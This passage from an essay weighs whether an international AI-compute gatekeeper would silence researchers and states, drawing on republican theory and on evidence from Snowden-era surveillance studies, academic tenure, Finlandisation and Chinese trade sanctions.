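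Schauer's analysis fits the vote less well than it fits the other two cases. He was mainly concerned with mistakes and uncertainty in a legal system that is trying to apply its rules. A state that fears for its permit may understand the rules perfectly but expect the gatekeeper to ignore them. Clearer rules would help it only if somebody could enforce them against the gatekeeper.

Enforcement also has to protect people who never came into conflict with the gatekeeper. Karst (1986), in *Chilling Effect*, explains that people too afraid to speak have not been prosecuted, so they cannot challenge the law themselves. American courts may let a defendant challenge it on their behalf. A court supervising the gatekeeper could likewise let a researcher who had lost her licence contest a vague rule on behalf of everyone the rule had silenced.

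### What republicans concede and what they dispute

Republicans can accept much of this case. Pettit allows that dominating a state can be justified when necessary to stop it from dominating or harming others. The sovereign liberties he describes also do not include building a system that could escape its makers' control.

Under Pettit's concession, safety can outweigh the harm of domination but does not remove it. The concession also covers only as much power as is necessary. If a gatekeeper could prevent dangerous training just as well while answering to a court, the danger would not justify doing without the court. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit's view that only states that represent their people can validly claim freedom from domination. If the challenge succeeds, a gatekeeper would have to justify its power even over a dictatorship, though preventing a catastrophe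 might well be justification enough.

The main dispute is over whether a gatekeeper's power can be confined to dangerous work. Bostrom's argument requires only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to solve international problems where failure would devastate civilisation. He says this power need not extend to making states cooperate on many other issues.

But the tools for exercising a narrow power may have many other uses. Bostrom himself expects that the High-tech Panopticon could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes, which would tempt its operators to use it widely. He accepts that even an unused surveillance system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody worse might later take control of it and use it. Similarly, a gatekeeper that can withhold chips from a reckless laboratory can also withhold them from a ministry to punish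 it for how it voted.

Technical design might help limit the gatekeeper's power. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties consent and shows each of them no more than they need to know. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building one but leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms inside chips that could detect whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. A mechanism that could report a large training run but could not switch off a hospital's software would give the gatekeeper less to threaten people with.

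These designs limit monitoring better than they limit punishment. The gatekeeper still needs a way to stop a forbidden run after detecting it, and sanctions or visa bans can be used against a country for any reason. The danger may also spread to ordinary computers, which would eventually become powerful enough to worry about if algorithms kept improving at the past rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They would restrict research to prevent the danger from spreading, which would leave ordinary computers alone but bring the coalition's power closer to control over speech.

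### How silence could make a gatekeeper less safe

The argument from danger also gives the gatekeeper a reason to protect its critics, because its safety tests could be wrong. A faulty test could lead it to approve a model that causes the kind of disaster it exists to prevent.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much fear could matter. Suppose 20 research groups read the gatekeeper's safety report, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If every group that finds it publishes, the chance that the gatekeeper hears about it is

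1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If only one in ten of those that find it dares to publish, each group has just a 1 per cent chance of finding and reporting the flaw. The gatekeeper's chance of hearing about it falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The flaw would go unreported 82 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if everyone spoke up. Real researchers often share training and blind spots, which would make the 12 per cent figure too optimistic. The general point still holds, because researchers who keep a discovery secret can't use it to correct the gatekeeper.

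Caution about training AI prevents some useful products but reduces the risk of catastrophe, whereas caution about safety criticism increases that risk. Anyone who thinks AI could kill billions of people should therefore be especially worried about a frightened research community.

The proposed treaty would be vulnerable to this problem because it relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find secret research. People who fear the coalition might still report their rivals, but they would be less willing to tell it that its inspections were failing or that its limits were too high.

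Secrecy can also make errors harder to find. Bostrom notes that some people might publish a dangerous secret because they think a government that uses secret information to justify harsh measures is dangerously unaccountable. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. His case shows that secrecy and accountability can conflict, but not that he was right to publish.

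A gatekeeper could hire its own critics, but they would depend on it for their salaries. An anonymous reporting channel might work better for outsiders, but the researcher in the example runs her experiments on the gatekeeper's models, so the gatekeeper could probably identify her from her report. She would be safer if an independent body granted her access that the gatekeeper could not cancel.

### What each side would need to show

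Defenders of the gatekeeper need evidence that some AI work is dangerous enough to stop by force, and that a power with stronger checks would fail to stop it. Their best argument is probably speed, since a court that took a year to approve an emergency shutdown could not stop a training run that finished in three months. This supports letting the gatekeeper act first and answer to a court afterwards. But a safety paper seldom creates an emergency, so the need for speed does not explain why the gatekeeper should be free to cancel a critic's licence.

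Republicans who accept the danger need to describe a gatekeeper that is subject to checks but could still act in time and reach every country capable of dangerous work. If they cannot, Pettit's own concession may require them to accept an unchecked one. They can keep the status claim, but they would then be saying that people should put up with a wrong to avoid a catastrophe.

The two sides also have a factual disagreement about how far fear spreads. If dependents avoid forbidden training but criticise and vote as freely as before, the gatekeeper has gained safety with little harm. If the permits also make them hide flaws and change their votes, the harm is much greater, and the gatekeeper may be getting less safety than it thinks.

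## Whether people silence themselves when no one punishes them

In June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed several mass surveillance programmes, including PRISM, which collected data from nine large internet companies. The leak gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether fear keeps people from doing legal things. Reading about terrorism in an encyclopedia was legal before and after the leak, so if people did less of it afterwards, fear would be a plausible reason.

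The NSA had the same power in July 2013 as in May, but many more people knew about it after Snowden's leak in June. Studies of the leak therefore test what Pettit calls inhibition, which depends on what people believe about a power. They can't measure the effect of a power that nobody has noticed.

### Wikipedia readers after the leak

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched the words listed under "terrorism" in a US Department of Homeland Security guide to monitoring social media. The topics included dirty bombs, suicide attacks and nuclear enrichment. Together the articles received more than 81 million views.

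To check that these topics were sensitive, he asked 415 internet users to rate them from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. That is below the midpoint of the scale, so the average rater thought avoidance slightly unlikely, but he takes it as a sign that monitoring would put people off.

Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent after the leak, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Such a comparison can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted a model that separates a sudden jump from a change in trend:

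views = baseline + *a* × month + *b* × (1 after the leak, 0 before) + *c* × months since the leak

Here *a* is the trend before the leak, *b* is the sudden change in June 2013 and *c* is the change in trend afterwards. In the model, the sudden fall was 995,085 views, more than 30 per cent of the May total.

One article distorted this result. The page on Hamas had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, but averaged about 72,000 in other months. Without that page, the sudden fall was just under 25 per cent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 each month to falling by about 26,000. With the page included, the change in trend was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a lasting chill depends on leaving it out. Doing so is reasonable, since interest in a war is weak evidence about the effects of surveillance. Still,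 the July 2014 peak came a year after the leak, so any fear did not stop those readers from looking up a war in the news.

Traffic to all of English Wikipedia also fell in June 2013, so Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most concern about privacy with articles that should have worried nobody.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
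| Terrorism, most sensitive topics | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The terrorism articles lost more readers than the others, but it is hard to say how many more. Their traffic fell by only 7 percentage points more than traffic to the articles on security agencies. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the gap grew to 18 points, with falls of 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security agency articles. Finding a statistically significant fall in one group but not in the other is also not enough to show that the groups differ. The Boston Marathon bombing in April had put terrorism in the news that spring, which may have raised the traffic from which the fall was measured.

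Some readers probably stayed away because of the leak. We can't tell from page views how many did, or what they were afraid of.

### Google searches, and the search for a replication

Marthews and Tucker had already studied the leak in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), using Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is over time. They followed 282 terms in 11 countries and had independent raters judge how sensitive each term was. Tucker reports in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that American searches for terms that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the US government fell by about 5 per cent. In the ten countries that trade most with the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

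Probably no one expected the NSA to punish them for looking up an eating disorder. If the leak caused that drop in searches, people may have disliked being watched or worried that their searches would become public. The result for other countries is less certain than the American one. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere. A later version of the paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), reports that users across the 11 countries searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble.

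Penney said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that the Google researchers had reproduced his Wikipedia findings. But the first version of their study came out two years before his article, and he followed them in using the government's word list and asking raters to judge each topic. The studies agree, but they examine the same event and share much of their method, so they support each other less than a fresh replication would.

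The closest thing to a newer replication followed the US Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. Women began to worry that data from period-tracking apps could be used against them. Penney, Danielle Keats Citron and Alexis Shore Ingber found that views of related Wikipedia articles fell after the decision, according to a summary of their essay by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). The method can therefore detect a similar fall after a different event. But several states had made abortion a crime, so these readers had an actual penalty to fear, and the case is weak evidence of whether people silence themselves when nobody punishes them.

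By contrast, Sören Preibusch (2015) concluded in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* that the public's privacy habits had hardly changed despite continuing news coverage. His finding is compatible with the others, since someone can stop searching for a topic without changing her privacy settings. But it counts against the idea that the leak frightened most people very much.

### An experiment with reminders of surveillance

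The studies of web traffic could not control who heard about the leak. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, solved that problem with an experiment on about 250 people. She reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government monitors the internet, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. She asked whether they would comment on the post or share it, and what they thought most Americans believed about the strikes.

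Stoycheff was testing the "spiral of silence" theory. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, the theory holds that people are less likely to state a political view publicly when they think the majority disagrees. She found that reminding people of government surveillance strengthened this tendency, mainly among those who thought the surveillance was justified.

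That last detail is hard to explain by fear of punishment. People who approve of surveillance usually think they have nothing to hide, so they should be the hardest to frighten. They may instead have taken the reminder as a cue to behave like good citizens. But the experiment was small, the finding concerns a subgroup of a subgroup, and participants gave up nothing by saying they would not comment on an imaginary post.

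A survey by the Pew Research Center also suggests that people worry about one another at least as much as about the government. Only 14 per cent of Americans were unwilling to discuss the Snowden leaks in person, but more than half of Facebook and Twitter users were unwilling to post about them there. The government's powers were the same in both settings, but a post can reach a person's friends, relatives and employer at once.

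### Why silence is hard to count

To measure self-censorship, a researcher has to know what people would have said without the fear. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney quotes, points out that if we take people's word that they were silenced, anyone can make the claim, but if we demand proof, there usually isn't any. American courts have leaned towards demanding proof. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs could point only to a "subjective" chill.

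Survey results can vary widely depending on the question. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his 2025 book *Chilling Effects*, Penney cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users, conducted after the news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. When asked about the effects of the scandal, 25 per cent said they now censored their Facebook posts, but 82 per cent said in answer to a more general question that they censored themselves on social media because of privacy concerns. Neither figure measures what people left out, so someone who decided against posting a holiday photograph may count the same as someone who kept quiet about a crime.

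Counting punishments doesn't solve the problem either, because a powerful party punishes nobody both when criticism is safe and when fear has silenced every critic. Suppose 100 people have a criticism to make, and the share who stay silent equals the chance of punishment for speaking. If that chance is *r*, the expected number of punishments is

100 × (1 − *r*) × *r*

| Chance of punishment for speaking | People who speak | Punishments |
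|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The formula is invented, but it shows why a clean record is ambiguous. Nine punishments could mean that the powerful party is fairly tolerant, or so harsh that only ten people dared to speak. Knowing how many people spoke would help only if we also knew how many had something to say.

A count of punishments also leaves out their effect on people who were not punished. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) found that people restrained themselves when others in their social networks received legal threats.

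### Four explanations and what they predict

If we could establish that people were keeping quiet, republican theorists would attribute it to unchecked power, while Schauer's theory would emphasise uncertain rules and fallible courts. An economist might look first at how severe the penalty is. Penney would explain the silence by the wish to conform.

Penney argues that uncertain people follow the relevant social norm, which can lead them to offer praise as well as to stay silent. A count of missing papers would therefore not include a frightened researcher who published a flattering paper.

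In his book he develops this into a general theory that draws on research into conformity, compliance and obedience. He told Hendrix that the usual theory wrongly assumes people know the law and deliberately choose to avoid its penalties. He thinks the response is often unconscious, and that evolution may have favoured it because people who defied their group were less likely to survive. *The Conforming Effect*, by Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, similarly argues that people under surveillance conform to what they take to be the group's norms, even when they don't realise it.

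Penney identifies four things that strengthen the effect:

- observation, or knowing that someone is watching
- uncertainty about the rules or about what the watcher will do
- personalisation, meaning that the threat is aimed at a particular person or group
- the power and authority of whoever makes the threat

According to Chen's *Book review* (2026), he scores different situations on these factors and concludes that personal threats have the greatest effect. If he is right, we may learn little from the Wikipedia study about how an AI gatekeeper would affect the researcher. Wikipedia's readers were part of a vast crowd. The gatekeeper knows her name, can see the experiments she runs on its models, gives no reasons for its decisions and has no competitors, so she faces all four factors.

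Levy (2022) found Penney's early statement of the theory persuasive in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, but the theory is so broad that it is hard to test. Chen illustrates it with passengers who queue at a bus stop because others might scold them for pushing in. If queueing and self-censorship result from the same process, that process also produces some very useful behaviour. The theory is also compatible with silence, praise or defiance, depending on which group's norm a person follows. The researcher's fellow scientists expect her to publish the flaw, while other licence holders may expect her to be tactful. Unless we specify the relevant norm in advance, either choice can seem to confirm the theory.

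Some of the examples in Penney's introduction don't look much like conformity. In Chula Vista, California, police send drones to emergencies, and some residents say they have become afraid to use their backyards. Nobody expects people to stay out of their backyards, so avoidance is a better explanation than conformity.

The four explanations do make different predictions about what would help.

| Explanation | Should reduce silence | Should make little difference |
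|---|---|---|
| Unchecked power | An enforceable limit on the power | A friendlier official with the same power |
| Vague rules | Clear rules | A lighter workload for the courts |
| Size of the penalty | A smaller loss, or somewhere else to go | Clearer rules with the same penalty |
| Wish to conform | Learning that others agree | Legal protection that leaves others' opinions unchanged |

Real changes seldom affect only one of these things. A right of appeal limits a gatekeeper's power and also produces rulings that clarify the rules. Power and conformity overlap too, because Penney counts power among the causes of conformity. He and the republicans disagree about authority under proper checks. Obedience research gives him reason to expect people to defer even to a well-supervised official, whereas republicans expect such deference to fade once people know the official can't hurt them.

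### When protection changes but the powerful party does not

Employment is a better test than surveillance because some employees are much harder to dismiss than others with the same employer. If unchecked power causes deference, the employees who are harder to dismiss should speak more freely.

American state judges provide some of the clearest evidence. Joanna Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, examined nearly all state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. She found that judges who needed the governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to vote for the government's side when a branch of government was a party to the case. She did not find the same pattern among judges who no longer had to worry about reappointment. Judges can favor the government in this way without a governor threatening anyone, although they may remember colleagues who lost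 their posts.

Evidence from workplace complaints also suggests that people keep quiet when losing their job would hurt them more. Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper studied complaints to the American agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work in *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2021). They reasoned that if fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, those with weaker cases will drop out first when losing a job becomes more harmful, so a larger share of the remaining complaints will have merit. They found this pattern when unemployment rose and after North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits in 2013. Employers' legal powers had not changed, but workers had worse alternatives to keeping their jobs. This fits the earlier calculation in which the researcher publishes once a rival supplier offers a substitute. The study can't show that power silences people without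 interference, because employers do sometimes retaliate.

The evidence on academics is more mixed. Tenure is supposed to protect professors from losing their jobs over what they teach or publish. For *Is Tenure Justified?* (2006), Stephen Ceci, Wendy Williams and Katrin Mueller-Johnson asked 1,004 American professors how colleagues would act if, for example, they wanted to study a controversial topic or discovered misconduct. Respondents expected full professors to be the boldest, but did not expect the same of associate professors, even those with tenure.

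A republican could point out that associate professors still need their seniors to promote them, so tenure removes only part of their dependence. But full professors are also older and better known, which might make them bold anyway. The study also recorded people's beliefs about how their colleagues behaved rather than the behavior itself.

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), by Cory Clark and colleagues, presents a harder case for republicans. The researchers surveyed 470 professors about conclusions that many in the field consider taboo, including claims about group differences. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and were just as afraid of the consequences, including dismissal. Almost all the respondents worried about social sanctions. Conformity theory predicts roughly this result, because tenure can't stop colleagues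 from shunning someone. Alternatively, professors may not trust tenure to protect them, in which case they do not regard their employer's power as checked.

Studies that follow the same people over time find a larger effect of tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi et al., 2025) tracked more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. After gaining tenure, they produced more novel work, though fewer of their papers became highly cited. Age alone doesn't explain the change, since it appeared at different points in the careers of people who gained tenure earlier or later. People seem to take more risks in their research once they can't lose their job over a failed project, though doing novel research is not the same as criticizing a powerful institution.

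### How selection can hide the effect of protection

Comparing tenured with untenured academics can mislead because universities choose who gets tenure. If outspoken people are less likely to get it, the tenured group will contain more naturally cautious people, which can hide any effect of tenure on how freely academics speak.

Suppose a university has 100 untenured academics. Fifty are bold and always speak their minds, and 50 are cautious and stay silent while their jobs are at risk. The university gives tenure to 20 of the bold ones and 40 of the cautious ones. Tenure then gives a quarter of those 40, or 10 people, the confidence to speak. Among the 60 with tenure, the share who speak is

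(20 + 10) ÷ 60 = 50%

Half of the original group spoke too, so a survey would find no difference, even though tenure had changed the behaviour of 10 people. Tenure could therefore have a real effect even though Clark and colleagues found equal levels of self-censorship. Selection can also exaggerate the effect of protection if confident people are better at winning tenure. And years of caution before tenure may leave people servile.

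Selection would also matter under an AI gatekeeper. Researchers who disliked asking permission might leave the field before anyone could survey them, and those who remained might honestly report that they felt free. A study could avoid much of this problem by randomly choosing which researchers first gained a right that the gatekeeper couldn't cancel, then comparing them with the rest.

### Do people value control for its own sake?

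All these studies concern what people do under someone's power. Economists have also tested whether people want control even when giving it up would bring them a better result.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) paired participants in a laboratory. One member of each pair could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let the other make both choices. Before handing over control, that person stated the least effort they would require from the partner. More effort made success more likely, so this minimum marked the point at which keeping control and giving it up seemed equally good to them.

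The same people later put a price on the gambles they had faced, this time with no decision to make. Suppose someone had been indifferent between keeping control and handing it over, but later valued the gamble she faced if she kept control at 100 and the one she faced if she handed it over at 117. The difference of 17 must be what control itself was worth to her. On average, participants valued the gambles under their partner's control about 17 per cent more highly than those under their own, so they had been giving up that much to keep control.

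People might have such a preference because they enjoy making choices, enjoy power over someone else, or dislike having another person determine what happens to them. In *Freedom, Power and Interference*, Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate these motives. They found that dislike of interference mattered more than enjoyment of freedom or power.

This result suggests that people object to another person's control and don't just enjoy exercising their own, which republicans may welcome. But in both experiments, a partner who had control used it to make a decision that affected the participant's earnings. That is closer to interference than to unused power, so a defender of negative liberty could accept every finding. An experimenter could test the republican idea more directly by giving the partner a veto, making it certain that the partner would never use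 it, and seeing whether participants would pay to have it removed.

The amount people would pay to remove a gatekeeper's veto wouldn't settle the status claim. People pay high prices for designer clothes and better seats at the opera, and nobody concludes that they are wronged without them. People who had lived under a gatekeeper all their lives might pay nothing because they saw nothing wrong with its veto. Wollstonecraft would not have decided the question of women's dependence by how much wives were willing to pay to end it.

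## Whether states and firms defer to a power that rarely acts

Governments and companies leave minutes, diaries and emails, which sometimes show what a minister or executive thought but did not say. There are no such records for the Wikipedia readers who stopped reading about dirty bombs. Studying organisations therefore offers a better chance of telling whether silence came from fear or agreement, although no two cases are similar enough to compare closely.

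Three questions help to identify *anticipatory deference*, which means giving way to a wish that the powerful party has not expressed:

- Had the powerful party punished similar conduct before?
- Did it demand what it got?
- Did the dependent privately hold a different view?

A dependent that privately shares the powerful party's view is agreeing with it. One that meets a demand to get something in return is bargaining, and one that does so only to escape a penalty is giving in to a threat. Anticipatory deference is most likely where nobody made a demand and the dependent privately disagreed.

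Past punishment matters because the causal claim, in its strict form, needs a case with no punishment to learn from.

### Finland and the Soviet Union

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944. It lost territory but kept its independence and its elections. In a 1948 treaty it promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, and to confer with Moscow if such an attack threatened. *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* (Arter, 2022) describes much of later Finnish diplomacy as an effort to avoid those military talks. In the late 1960s West German conservatives turned "Finlandisation" into a term of abuse against Willy Brandt's attempts to improve relations with the communist East.

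Finnish governments stayed officially silent when Soviet troops invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In the 1970s a leading Helsinki publisher decided against publishing a translation of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, although in 1963 it had published his novel about a Soviet labour camp, with barbed wire on the cover. Holmila and Ahonen's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* adds that the Soviet invasion of 1939 gradually became taboo, and that schoolbooks changed to suit the new version of history. Finnish delegates of that period would have failed Pettit's straight-talk test.

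Luostarinen and Suikkanen (2004), in *Illusions of Friendship*, counted mentions of other countries in Finnish newspapers of all political leanings between 1945 and the end of the century, mainly on national celebration days. Only 8.1 per cent of 222 mentions of the Soviet Union or Russia were negative, compared with 45.2 per cent for the United States. In 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Finland had joined the European Union, the negative share for Russia reached 30 per cent. In 1968, the year of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the papers hardly mentioned the Soviet Union at all. The American figure rests on only about 31 mentions. Newspapers may also be unusually polite to neighbours on a national holiday, though politeness doesn't explain why they were so much more negative about the United States.

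### What Moscow asked for

Law and Soviet pressure directly caused some of this silence. The 1947 peace treaty prohibited anti-Soviet propaganda, and a 1948 change to Finnish criminal law made journalists liable to two years in prison for slandering a foreign state, if the president chose to press charges. The Soviet embassy read the papers closely and complained to the foreign ministry. Kortti (2022), in *Cold War Finnish News Journalism*, reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev protested to President Urho Kekkonen about Finnish writers digging in "the dustbins of history".

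Moscow had also shown its power over Finnish politics. In 1958 a new Finnish coalition left out the communist-led party that had won the most seats. According to Lavery's *All of the President's Historians* (2003), the Soviet Union froze trade talks and slowed other diplomatic contact, and the government fell by the end of the year. It was the first Finnish cabinet to resign under Soviet pressure. In 1970 Moscow ruled out Finnish membership of a planned Nordic economic community. Arter says it then accepted a Finnish trade agreement with Western Europe only on condition that Kekkonen stayed in office, so parliament set the constitution aside and gave him four more years without an election.

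Finns also gave up things that nobody in Moscow seems to have asked for. In the early 1970s some companies that traded heavily with the Soviet Union, including a maker of tights, refused to advertise in the right-wing newspaper *Uusi Suomi*. The centre-right National Coalition stayed out of government for years for what politicians called "general reasons", meaning that someone important would object. The Soviet embassy they were deferring to was itself divided on the question. After the party did well in the 1979 election, one of the embassy's two leading men would apparently have accepted it in government, while the other was probably behind a *Pravda* article attacking it.

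Many of the people who deferred disagreed in private. Juho Paasikivi, president from 1946 to 1956, designed the policy of accommodation but wrote in his diary that the lies it required were destroying the nation's soul. In 1985, the Soviet ambassador and Mauno Koivisto, Kekkonen's successor as president, both tried to stop a publisher from releasing the diaries. The books appeared, and the only consequence was a Soviet protest. But some young radicals of the 1970s praised the Soviet Union because they sincerely admired it.

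### Prudence or servility

Historians disagree about who was responsible. Lavery reports that Timo Vihavainen blames the Finns themselves, because their politicians courted Moscow to beat domestic rivals. Jukka Nevakivi sees a break between Paasikivi, who recognised Soviet security interests but kept Moscow out of domestic politics, and Kekkonen, who exploited crises with Moscow to stay in power. Jukka Tarkka defends Kekkonen as a realist and blames opportunistic elites. Kekkonen's biographer Juhani Suomi, who for years had privileged access to the president's papers, gives the most favourable account. Hannu Rautkallio, Kekkonen's harshest critic, relied on British and American archives, which Suomi considers biased against Finland.

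They also disagree about the press. Kortti argues that Finnish journalism leaned towards America until the late 1960s, and that deference to Moscow only really began then. English Phrasings' *The Silent Estate*, a review of Esko Salminen's history of the press, notes that editors and politicians imposed the limits on themselves. Salminen distinguishes *passive* self-censorship, out of real concern about Soviet reprisals, from *active* self-censorship, used to get ahead. Both might have led journalists to make the same cuts.

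Holmila and Ahonen give the strongest evidence that Finns conceded more than they had to. The Soviet Union pressed for joint military exercises in 1974 and 1978, the Finns refused, and Moscow backed down. Holmila and Ahonen also think Finland could have signed its Western trade agreement without the matching Eastern one it signed to placate Moscow. That is hard to reconcile with Arter's account of what Moscow extracted in return for the same agreement. The refusals we know about may also be misleading, because Finnish leaders probably refused when they expected to succeed.

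One comparison suggests that Soviet power alone did not decide whether a Finnish government survived. Between 1949 and 1951 Paasikivi kept a government in office despite constant Soviet criticism, but in 1958 Kekkonen let a government he disliked fall. Soviet pressure was heavier in 1958, which may explain part of the difference, but Kekkonen also gained from Soviet displeasure in a way that Paasikivi had not.

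A Finnish academic in 1975 had more to fear from Helsinki than from Moscow. President Kekkonen could advance or end careers, and loyalty to his Soviet policy became a test of patriotism. The economist Tauno Tiusanen, who had described the dreadful state of the Soviet economy, felt it best to leave the country. A distant power can get much deference if local people enforce it for their own benefit. Republicans can count this deference as an effect of Soviet power, but the academic was responding to threats from his own countrymen.

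Habit also seems to have played a part. Holmila and Ahonen observe that deference was worst among the generation that came of age in the early 1970s, after the fear of occupation had faded. Fear of invasion can't be the whole explanation, because it should have made the veterans the most deferential. In January 1991, with the Soviet Union close to collapse, Koivisto still called Baltic independence an internal Soviet matter, while demonstrators in Helsinki demanded his resignation.

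### What it costs to meet the Dalai Lama

In China's case, economists can estimate the punishment. The Chinese government opposes any official meeting with the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan spiritual leader, and often threatens countries that hold one. In *Paying a visit*, Fuchs and Klann (2013) studied exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and checked whether exports fell below the prediction after a meeting.

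Mail & Guardian's *China's big economic stick* (2011) reports the main result from an earlier version. When a head of state or government met the Dalai Lama, their country's exports to China fell by an average of 8.1 or 16.9 per cent, depending on the estimation method. The drop was mainly in machinery and transport equipment and faded within about two years. The effect appeared only after Hu Jintao took power in 2002.

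The effect varies widely around the average. Schmitz (2010) reported that American exports to China were heading for a record in the year Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama, though they might have grown even faster without the meeting. *How do firms respond to political tensions?* (2019), by Fuchs, Faqin Lin and Cui Hu, examined how the effect varied from firm to firm. That variation bears on a suggestion by Alistair Thornton, a China analyst, in The Diplomat (2010) that Chinese companies might be cutting trade without any order from above. If so, part of the "punishment" was anticipatory deference by Chinese importers to their own government.

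Fuchs and Klann measured what happened to leaders who accepted a meeting. Leaders who expected the heaviest losses may have refused one, so their countries would not appear in the data as punished. The true threat could therefore be larger than 8.1 or 16.9 per cent, and their data cannot show how many leaders the threat deterred.

### Norway after the Nobel Peace Prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. China demanded an apology and a guarantee that no Chinese activist would win again, according to Taiwan Sentinel. The Norwegian government could offer neither, because the committee is independent of it. China cancelled high-level meetings, shelved talks on a free-trade agreement, restricted scientific and artistic exchanges and obstructed imports of Norwegian salmon. The Diplomat (2016) called most of these sanctions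 symbolic.

Norwegian exports to China rose by more than 50 per cent between 2010 and 2014, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott*, but they might have risen faster without the sanctions. In *Too big to fault*, the economist Ivar Kolstad estimated the difference using a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other countries that represents Norway without the sanctions. He found that Norway lost between $780 million and $1.3 billion of direct exports to China in 2011–13, including $125–176 million of fish. Exports were back to normal by 2014. Sverdrup-Thygeson also concluded that trade suffered less than many had predicted, and that China is slower to impose economic punishment than people often assume.

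Norway was defiant at first, then changed its conduct. Kolstad found that Norway's votes on human rights resolutions at the United Nations moved closer to China's straight after the prize. In 2014 the prime minister, the foreign minister and the speaker of parliament declined to meet the Dalai Lama when he visited Oslo. The speaker had once led parliament's Tibet committee and presumably still sympathised with Tibet. Relations resumed in December 2016, after Norway promised in a joint statement not to support actions that undermined China's core interests.

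Most of this was a response to interference. China had punished Norway and made its demands clear, and the 2016 statement was a bargain on poor terms. The refusal to meet the Dalai Lama comes closer to anticipatory deference, but by then the freeze had lasted more than three years. Norwegian ministers probably wanted to restore meetings and trade talks rather than exports, which had largely recovered.

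### Votes for aid and votes from fear

A state may also change its vote because someone has paid it to. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid led recipients to vote with the United States. Grants and general budget support, which governments can spend fairly freely, had the clearest effect. They found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors.

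Buying a state's vote differs from threatening the state in what happens if it refuses. Suppose a poor country has a health budget of 100. If a donor offers 10 more for the country's vote, refusing leaves the budget at 100. If the donor threatens to cut 10 unless it gets the vote, refusing leaves the budget at 90. Either way, the country has 10 more if it complies than if it refuses, so a study of aid and voting could find the same pattern in both cases. For Pettit, though, the offer adds an option, while the threat removes the option of refusing and keeping the full budget.

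The difference fades with time. After ten years the extra 10 pays for nurses, and losing it would feel like a penalty even if the donor still thought of it as a gift. A fearful state may also change votes that nobody has tried to buy, even on subjects the donor barely follows, because it doesn't know which votes matter to the donor. A researcher could look for this by comparing votes the donor had lobbied on with votes it had not.

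### Companies and the platforms they rely on

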